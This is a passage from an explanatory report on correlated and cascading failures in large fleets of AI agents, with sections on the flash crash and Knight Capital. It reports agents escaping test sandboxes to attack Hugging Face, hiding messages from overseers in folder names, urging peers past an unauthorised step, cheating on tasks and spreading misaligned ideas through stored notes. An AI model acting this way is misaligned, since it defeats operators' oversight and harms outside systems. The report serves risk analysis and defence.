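To estimate the floor, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left. The floor was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Even an unlimited number of such models would only halve the variance, about as much as two independent models would.

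Across the 21 pairs of models, the correlation rose with the models' general ability, whether the researchers measured ability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes in head-to-head comparisons. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that two highly capable models from different companies have more similar remainders than two weak models from the same company, so buying from more providers would not address the main cause of the correlation.

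Seven models is a small sample for that conclusion. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the statistical tests probably look stronger than they should. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs and resampled whole models to avoid this problem. Ross and colleagues list models from four companies, two from each, so at most four pairs shared a provider. A moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Averaging five answers also removes random variation that would help to separate individual copies.

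The finding about ability is disputed too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger programming models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided the simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. The studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, Nogueira and colleagues counted tests that models failed in common, and Ross and colleagues compared trading decisions with no single right answer. An operator can't safely assume that a better model will make a fleet's failures either more or less correlated.

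Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 about two-thirds through. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the researchers replaced a growing share of them with copies of one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

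When the agents had an accurate signal of the asset's value, agreement helped, and the price followed the true value more closely as the number of agents grew. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The model that traded most aggressively to close the gap did best.

In another experiment, every agent also received eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was vague and mixed, every order the agents placed still moved the price in the right direction. When all eight pieces were claims that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30%, the results reversed, and the price strayed further from the true value as the share of agents rose. In an all-agent market, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price the right way,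 depending on the model. Random traders' errors offset one another, whereas the agents were mostly wrong at the same time.

The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow bad instructions. Since each market contained copies of only one model, the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better. It is better evidence about the danger of a shared input than about capable models reasoning alike. The equivalent for the retailer would be a delivery database that marked every parcel as lost. Copies that reliably followed the database would do excellent work on most days but would refund every customer on the day it was wrong.

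### Which kinds of variety help

Each kind of variety among the copies costs money and protects against only some failures, though common advice is to vary everything. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, for example, recommends different models, training approaches, prompts and ways of reasoning.

Kohli's simulation tests several remedies on the same problem. Agents manage the investments of many clients, with price movements drawn from 33 years of real returns on 20 American shares. Most of the agents depend on one dominant model provider. The simulation measures the size of the worst market-wide falls that the agents themselves cause over five days.

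| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Spreading each trade over 5 days | −24% |
| Spreading each trade over 10 days | −36% |
| Giving agents different thresholds for selling | −52% |
| Adding strong random noise to each agent's opinions | +12% |

Ten providers didn't help because the models' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The market-wide falls came from automatic rules that told agents to sell when prices became volatile, and those rules were similar whichever model an agent used. Mixing providers did help when a single provider went wrong. A false signal pushed the market down by up to 1.05% when it reached a dominant provider with 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When the false signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether one provider dominated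 or all ten were equal. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, so the percentages won't carry over to a real fleet, but it is probably still true that a remedy works only if it varies whatever makes the copies fail.

*Mixed providers.* By the variance formula, the retailer could cut its standard deviation from 100 errors to 71 by splitting the fleet between two models with independent errors, or to 32 with ten such models. If copies of different models still had a correlation of 0.06, ten models would cut it only to 80. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, argue mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that a fleet on one shared model keeps a minimum level of risk however large it grows, and that monitoring can't remove it. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Their numbers are only illustrative,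 and mixing models can't remove the part of that minimum risk that comes from a shared input.

The retailer could also have several models work on each case and take a majority vote. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. No combination they tried beat the best single model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that an operator should choose the most accurate models if errors are independent, but that when errors are correlated, extra models eventually stop helping because they can't remove the uncertainty they share.

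A second model can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) gives a formula that predicts the net gain from the pair's accuracy, the gap between the two models' accuracies and the correlation between their right and wrong answers. Ali tested the formula on 767,520 answers from ten open models. Without readjustment, it ranked pairs well on a set of agent tasks in digital forensics (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect) and less well on one set of science questions (0.51). An operator can collect the inputs to such a formula in an ordinary trial.

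*Varied prompts.* Nogueira and colleagues found almost no benefit from varying programming prompts, but *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that 12 different checking prompts judged proofs better than the best single prompt repeated 12 times. The results probably differ because the programming prompts changed only the style of work, by asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution, whereas each proof-checking prompt covered a different aspect of the proof. Merging all 12 into one long prompt did no better than the basic prompt. The retailer should therefore give its checks separate jobs, such as confirming the customer's identity in one and the order's history in another, and not expect much from rewording the same request.

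*Staggered timing.* If the copies read a new delivery file at random times over six hours, a bad file reaches about 3% of them in the first ten minutes. Staggering prevents errors only if someone notices the early ones and stops the remaining copies, and it works only for jobs that can wait. Randomizing when the copies act is safer than randomizing their judgement. In Kohli's simulation, noise in the agents' opinions made them trade about ten times as much and left clients worse off.

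*A different model as checker.* If a checker catches 95% of the example fleet's 10 daily errors, one gets through every two days. If it shares half the agent's blind spots, about five get through each day. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested whether a checker from another model family would have different blind spots and found that it didn't. Google's Gemma and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen made more similar errors than two sizes of Qwen did. The second stage added the most, 10 points, where its errors were least like those of the model it replaced, and 3 points where they were most alike. The study covered only six set-ups, so this is suggestive at best.

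Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used models to grade other models. The graders marked shared mistakes as correct, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The retailer should measure a checker on mistakes its own agent has made, since a checker may catch planted errors easily and still miss real ones. For a first shortlist, Tieman and Markou offer a test that needs only the models' written answers. It uses a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts share beyond what their mix of characters would explain. Pairs in the most dissimilar fifth had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs in the most similar fifth. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a fleet safer.

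An ordinary program may be the most independent checker. A rule that rejects any refund larger than the original payment can have bugs, but a persuasive message from a customer won't change its result. Gradient Institute recommends using such rules alongside human review and suggests treating unanimous agreement between agents in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign.

### The case for identical copies

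The great advantage of identical copies is that a single fix repairs all of them. If the retailer finds a wording that tricks its agent, it can change the instructions once and protect 10,000 copies. With ten different models, it would have to test the wording on each one, perhaps write several fixes, and check that none of them caused a new problem. Each model would also need its own 300,000 clean tests. A fault that hits every copy is also easier to notice and reproduce than ten faults that each appear now and then.

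Choosing models for accuracy can also make firms' decisions more alike. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real CVs. Firms hired the best applicants when they all used the newest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more correlated. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better on average, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Other applicants lost out. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about a fifth of applicants received no interviews, compared with fewer than 1% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random.

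Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the use of one algorithm across a whole field such as hiring or lending. They doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they argue that considerations of personal agency count both for and against it. They also warn against a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest. Yet in 2021 Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg proved that society can end up worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is the most accurate one available.

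Their defence concerns whether decisions are fair and informative, but a fleet that can delete accounts raises a different worry, that the harm may be permanent. Fixing the fault protects future customers but doesn't bring back money already lost. Identical copies therefore make most sense where mistakes are easy to undo and the operator can fix the fault before many accumulate. For the retailer, that probably means using one well-tested model to edit customer records, and requiring account closures to pass a second check that has been shown to catch the first model's mistakes.

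## Tracing how small mistakes grow

Copies that read the same bad delivery file fail from a shared cause, but one copy's error can also cause errors in others. Suppose one copy of the retailer's agent wrongly marks a parcel as lost. A second copy reads the record and refunds the customer, and a third sees the refund and opens a claim against the courier. The first mistake has led to two more, although the second and third copies followed their instructions.

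The growth factor, g, measures this. It is the average number of further errors that each error directly causes. If g is 0.5, ten original errors cause five more, those five cause 2.5 on average, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total for each original error is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

| Growth factor g | Total errors per original error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
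| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit, until nothing is left to affect |

At g = 0.9, the example fleet's 10 errors a day would become 100. A small change in g matters most near 1, where going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. At g = 2, one error becomes more than 16,000 after 13 rounds, or more than one per copy in the fleet.

The total also varies widely around its average. If the number of further errors that each error directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, then at g = 0.9 about four in ten original errors cause no further errors, but the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. An operator can therefore go weeks without a serious cascade even when g is close to 1.

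### Retries

Software usually resends a failed request. Suppose the agent's refund tool calls the retailer's order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a bank's gateway, which calls a database. Each of the four callers makes up to four attempts before it reports failure, which is a reasonable setting for any one of these programs. If the database is down, the gateway tries it four times and gives up. The payment service calls the gateway four times in all, so the database receives 16 requests. The order service's attempts raise that to 64, and the refund tool's to 256, or 4^4.

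The full 256 requests arrive only if every attempt fails. If each attempt has the same independent chance of failing, the average is about 2 requests when half of attempts fail, 10 when 90% fail and 92 when 99% fail. These averages are close to 1/(1 − g), with the failure rate as g, until the 256-request limit starts to lower them. Retries also add load, which causes more failures and so more retries. This loop can keep a service down after the original fault has gone, a pattern engineers call a retry storm.

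Agents add another layer of retries. When the refund tool reports failure, the model may decide to call it again, and four such decisions would turn 256 requests into 1,024. It may also write a program that keeps sending the request. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The experiment was built around scarcity, but runaway loops and unlimited retries also occur in deployed agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 failures in such agents that includes both.

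Retries can also repeat the harm. If the bank pays a refund but the confirmation gets lost, the bank may pay it again on the next attempt. Attaching a unique reference number to each refund lets the bank recognise the repeat and ignore it.

### Hand-offs

In a hand-off, one agent's output becomes another's input. The first agent may have guessed, but the text it passes on often doesn't mark the guess as uncertain, so the second agent treats it as a fact and builds on it. The third agent then sees the claim in two places, which makes it look confirmed.

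*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

Making agents more suspicious would help when a source lies to them but hurt when they need to rely on facts that only their teammates know. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As that rate rose, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option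 and the facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%.

The best-known attempt to count such failures is MAST (the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They analysed more than 200 logs from seven systems and identified 14 types of failure. According to *Silent Failure*, 42% of failures came from poor specifications, such as ambiguous prompts, 37% from misalignment between agents and 21% from inadequate checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger MAST dataset of more than 1,600 logs and reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't remove these failures.

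The MAST shares show where failures begin, but not how many further errors each one causes, so they can't give a value for g. A later classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), is meant to help detect trouble early. It covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication failures are harmless.

### Does the structure of the group matter?

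*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small group, testing 260 combinations of model, task set and structure. Each structure had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

| Structure | How the agents' work is combined | Error amplification | Tasks failed | Extra turns of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 53% | – |
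| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks it | 4.4 | 54% | 285% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 55% | 515% |
| Decentralised | The agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 52% | 263% |
| Independent | A program joins the answers without checking them | 17.2 | 63% | 58% |

The amplification column estimates, from the text in the logs, how much extra computing work coordination failures create. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents doesn't mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks, compared with a single agent, at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average failure rates in the table imply ratios from 0.98 to 1.18. Amplification didn't help to predict performance once the researchers allowed for other features of the groups, such as efficiency. An operator shouldn't treat 17.2 as a value of 1/(1 − g),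 especially since the independent agents never saw one another's work and so couldn't pass errors on.

The evidence that checking helps is stronger. In the three structures where a coordinator or other agents checked the work, factual errors were 23% lower on average than with a single agent, while in the independent groups they were 5% higher. Whether a group did better than a single agent depended on the task. Centralised groups scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, but 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. The largest groups in the study had nine agents, so its results are weak evidence about a fleet of thousands.

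*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition for when an error spreads through a group. It uses the chance β that an agent with the error passes it along a given link in one step, the chance δ that an agent drops the error in that step, and a measure of how densely the links connect the group, ρ(A). The error grows when:

β × ρ(A) > δ

For ten agents that all message one another, ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, is 9. If each agent drops a wrong claim 30% of the time, the number of agents holding it will grow if the claim has more than a 1 in 30 chance of crossing each link. For one hub connected to nine other agents, ρ(A) is 3 and the threshold rises to 1 in 10.

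That arithmetic favours hubs, as do Kim, Gu and colleagues' amplification figures. However, *From Spark to Fire* reports experiments in which errors quickly saturated groups built around a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. The difference probably depends on whether the hub checks each piece of work, which can stop an error, or only relays messages, which can send the error to everybody.

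### Imitation

An agent can also imitate another's conduct. Suppose a copy of the retailer's agent skips an identity check for an upset customer and writes in the shared notes, "Check waived, refund issued." Another copy with a similar customer reads the note, assumes that waiving the check is acceptable, does the same and leaves a second note. Each note makes the exception look more like a policy to copies that read it later.

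In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments during security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately, but some left messages in a software store that others could reach. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and 700 joined the attack.

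Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns that contributed, along with cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible and communicating without authorisation. In one case, an agent recognised that the next step would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

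It is unclear how much of this was imitation. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may only have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. The tests also ran with reduced safeguards. We can't calculate g from the number of agents that joined, because we don't know how many would have done the same alone.

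Laboratory experiments measure this growth more clearly. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote messages designed to make an agent adopt an idea and pass it on. If each meeting has a chance p of passing on the idea, the idea tends to spread when an agent meets more than 1/p others, which is the same as g exceeding 1. When an agent had stored the idea in the file it loaded at the start of every session, p was 55%, so two meetings were enough. When the idea was in another file, p was 17%, so it took six.

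So far, this kind of spread seems easy to mitigate. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to write messages that would get past it. In many cases, a warned agent also talked the other agent out of the idea. Newer, more capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread ideas this way but no evidence of great success. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

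Their messages were deliberately constructed, and a warning is less certain to work against the quieter influence of seeing many peers do something. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that harmful goals passed between sessions through stored notes survived both auditing and blocking of those notes. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future, and that companies should include it in their risk reports. Imitation is also the mechanism that fits least well with the sceptic's view that fleets are ordinary software, since a ticket machine doesn't pick up behaviour from other ticket machines.

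### Estimating g from logs

When g is below 1 and the error rate is fairly steady, g equals the share of errors caused by earlier errors. An operator can estimate it by finding that share in a random sample. If earlier errors caused 25 of 100 sampled errors, g is about 0.25, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.34, and each original error leads to an average of about 1.33 errors, including itself.

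To find the cause of an error, the operator lists everything the copy read before it acted, including records, messages, notes and failure reports, and checks whether an earlier error produced any of it. The operator then replays the case in a simulation with that item corrected. If the error disappears, the earlier one caused it. If it remains, the two errors may only share a common cause, such as the same faulty instruction, and shouldn't count towards g.

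Tracing a mistake by hand takes a lot of work. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several tools for tracing a failure to the agent and step responsible, including a small model trained on replayed logs and deliberately planted faults. Operators can also plant faults to measure how many errors they cause. If 200 false "parcel lost" notes in a simulated system lead to 60 wrong refunds, each note causes an average of 0.3 wrong refunds.

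An estimate of g, the average number of further errors each error causes, should include every mechanism at once. Suppose each error leads on average to 0.4 more through hand-offs, 0.3 through imitation and 0.25 through retries that duplicate a payment. Alone, these would multiply errors by 1.7, 1.4 and 1.3. Together they give g = 0.95, which multiplies errors by 20. Refused requests whose only harm is added load need a separate g, equal to the share of requests that fail and get retried.

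An operator who misses links between errors will underestimate g, the average number of further errors that each error directly causes. If the true value is 0.9 and the operator finds only two-thirds of the links, the estimate will be 0.6, and the predicted total will be 2.5 errors for each original one instead of 10. Staff who correct records every evening keep g down, so it may rise if the fleet grows and the staff does not. During an outbreak, the sampling method underestimates g because the newest errors haven't had time to cause others. Dividing the number of errors in each round by the number in the round before then gives a better estimate.

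### Lowering g, and what it costs

The simplest remedy for retries is to allow them at only one layer, which cuts the worst case from 256 requests to 4. An operator can also set a retry budget, such as 10% of original requests, so that retries never raise total load by more than a tenth. On ordinary days this limit blocks almost no retries. If 1% of a million requests fail independently, 10,000 need a second attempt and about 100 of those fail again, well within the budget of 100,000. On a day when half of all requests fail, only a fifth of the failures can be retried, and the customers who made the other requests have to wait or go without.

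The software around the model has to enforce the limit on attempts, because an agent that has used them all may look for another way to finish the job. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. An agent that is allowed to hand a failed refund to a person has less reason to keep trying.

Waiting longer before each retry, such as one, two and then four seconds, gives a struggling service time to recover. But 10,000 copies that fail together will also retry together unless the waits are random. If each copy picks a random moment within a four-second window, about 2,500 retry each second. The three waits can add up to seven seconds to a response. Delays don't reduce the number of retries if the outage outlasts them, so they work best with a retry budget.

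A check at a hand-off can have a large effect when g is near 1. In the example with g = 0.95, a check that catches half of the bad hand-offs lowers their contribution from 0.4 to 0.2, which brings g down to 0.75 and the multiplier from 20 to 4. The check that takes the least work is often to have the second agent look up the courier's record itself instead of relying on the first agent's note. Fuller checking takes much more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues' centralised groups took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and completed less than a third as many tasks for the same amount of text. Any check will also delay some correct work.

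Isolating copies removes hand-offs and imitation altogether, if the copies can't message one another or write anything another copy will read. It also prevents them from sharing useful discoveries. In a search for software vulnerabilities, 45 of Anthropic's agents with a shared forum found 266, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. But roughly half of the group's finds were in places where the separate agents hadn't been told to look. In the places both searched, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient, so isolation may not reduce efficiency much when the work divides cleanly.

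Partial isolation is often enough. The retailer's copies need to read order histories but not one another's reasons for making exceptions, and they shouldn't be able to edit the instructions they load at the start of each session. Isolation also needs testing, because agents may find channels the operator didn't intend. OpenAI wiped the message board in July without realising its significance, and within days the agents had built another by hiding messages in folder names. An operator should list every service that more than one copy can write to and search its logs for text that looks like a message.

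## Comparing the speed of harm with the speed of response: lessons from automated trading

The harm an error does is roughly the rate of harmful actions times the response time, however the error starts. At the example fleet's rate of 694 actions a minute, a fault that the retailer takes 45 minutes to find and stop affects about 31,000 actions.

An operator can also work out how much time it has to respond from how much harm it can bear. Someone who needs 15 minutes to repair an error can repair 32 in an eight-hour day. A fault that spoils one action in ten makes 32 errors in 28 seconds. A team of five can repair 160 errors a day, and the fault would make that many in two minutes and 18 seconds. Nobody can notice a problem, decide what to do and shut down 10,000 copies that quickly, so the retailer needs an automatic stop, a slower fleet or a much bigger repair team.

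Small faults can do as much harm as large ones because they take longer to notice. A fault that spoils one action in 10,000 adds 100 errors a day across the fleet, or 700 in a week, about as many as the larger fault causes in ten minutes.

Multiplying a rate by a time gives the right total only if the rate is steady. If each error causes more than one further error on average, the rate climbs. Suppose a fault starts at one error a minute and the rate doubles every five minutes. It causes about 3,700 errors if it is stopped after 45 minutes and about 1,800 if it is stopped after 40, so about half the harm happens in the last five minutes.

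Financial markets have the best records of automated systems doing harm faster than people could respond. Exchanges log every trade, and regulators investigated two of the worst cases in detail.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account of the day at length. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the report, gave more figures in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010).

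| Time (Eastern) | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Waiting buy orders total 15,000 contracts, down from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, passing many back and forth |
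| 2:45:28 | Only about 1,000 contracts of buy orders remain, and the exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The fund group wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to sell contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. But volume is a poor guide to how many contracts people want to buy and keep. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often but hold little at any moment, bought from the program and then traded the contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they accounted for 49% of all trading but added only about 200 contracts to their combined holdings, according to the joint report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini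 trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The extra trading made the program sell faster.

This loop has a growth factor like the one for errors. If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program sells 0.09 × m more contracts. The selling sustains itself once m exceeds about 11. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, quotes the report's comparison with an earlier sale by the same fund group. The earlier sale combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May, selling the same number took 20 minutes.

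The fall then spread to individual shares, partly because many other firms cut back or stopped trading. They told the SEC that they had reached their limits on losses or holdings, or couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Each pause was prudent, but together they left few buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman found it striking that the whole market had not come up with about $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The retailer could have a similar problem if every copy, unsure about a strange delivery file, passed its customer to a human clerk at the same moment.

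People still disagree about the cause. According to the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the CME, which runs the E-mini, objected that the fund group had made less than 5% of sales in the period the CME cited. Berman replied to such objections that the order did its damage over several minutes by changing how other traders behaved, so its individual sales need not line up with each fall in price.

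The role of high-frequency traders is also in dispute. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by taking the last contracts on offer at the best price just before it moved. The 2017 version instead emphasizes that the traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell, and that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

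Other researchers have proposed explanations for the crash that include a breakdown in the link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index, and abnormal trading patterns in the hours beforehand. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, the following year. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) had already written in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

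By the time of the pause, the fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Heavy selling alone therefore doesn't explain the fall. The shortage of buyers mattered at least as much, and buyers returned after the pause.

The exchange's software paused trading without any of this information. The SEC then needed about three months to gather the order data for shares alone. If the exchange had needed to understand the fault first, the pause would have come months too late.

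### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for 45 minutes. The findings below come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 it installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg and used the same switch to turn on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

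From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had 89 minutes to find the mistake before the market opened.

At 9:30, customers' orders reached the servers. Seven handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders after Knight had already bought or sold the shares its customers wanted. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order and 1,500 a second. Knight's trades moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and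 had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's senior staff noticed a large position growing as soon as the market opened, but the firm spent most of the 45 minutes finding out what was wrong. The position was in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, which hid where the trades came from. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

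Knight's engineers then made the problem worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC doesn't say how much the rate of bad orders rose, but it could have risen as much as eightfold if the servers shared the work evenly. A wrong fix can raise the rate of harm as well as lengthen the response time, which is an argument for stopping a fleet of agents before trying to repair it.

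Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have started blocking orders after about one second. The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data to quote real prices. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could send orders by mistake.

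### What carries over to AI agents

Neither case involved a language model, but some of their features will recur in any large fleet of AI agents, most obviously a shared signal. In the E-mini market, many programs responded to the same prices and volumes. At Knight, one switch turned on the same defective function on every server that still had it. The retailer's copies share instructions and a delivery database, and either could act as such a signal.

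The flash crash also involved feedback through a quantity that the programs both read and changed. This can happen with quantities other than prices. Suppose the copies can book delivery slots and are instructed to book early when slots run low. Each early booking makes slots scarcer, so other copies book even earlier, and the slots run out although customers want no more deliveries than usual. An operator can look for these loops in advance by listing everything the copies both consult and affect, such as stock levels, queues and budgets. Knight had the opposite problem, because its router lacked feedback that would have stopped it. The retailer would have the same problem if a copy issued refunds without checking whether the customer had already had one.

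Other features of Knight's failure may not apply to AI agents. Language-model agents usually take seconds or minutes over each action, while Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. The example fleet averages about 12 actions a second and would need four days to match Knight's 4 million trades. This gives people more time to respond, but an agent's action can cost more than a trade. Knight lost about $115 per trade on average, while a wrongly closed account costs the retailer $2,000 in the earlier example. In the extreme case where every action for 45 minutes wrongly closed an account, the retailer would lose about $62 million. Agents can also write programs that act much faster than they do, as Anthropic's agents did to request a job slot 30 times a second.

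Many settings where agents work also have no market price. In the flash crash, the exchange could use the price to trigger a pause, and low prices eventually attracted buyers. The retailer has no single number that shows its fleet is in trouble, and nobody profits by correcting its wrong refunds. But errors may also be less likely to compound without a price, since a wrong refund doesn't make the next one more likely unless another copy reads about it. A fleet outside a market is probably less prone to sudden crashes but also less likely to recover without help.

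Finally, many trades can be cancelled. Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 after the flash crash, according to PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Trading losses can't always be reversed, as Knight's $460 million loss shows, but even unwanted shares can be sold for something. The retailer can reverse an edit to a record and perhaps recover a refund, but it can't unsend a message or restore data it never backed up.

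When an action can't be undone, a fast response protects only later customers, so the check has to come before the action. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about regulation in general. They argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk when AI systems act on their own, because people can't foresee what a system will do or control it closely enough.

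### AI agents in markets

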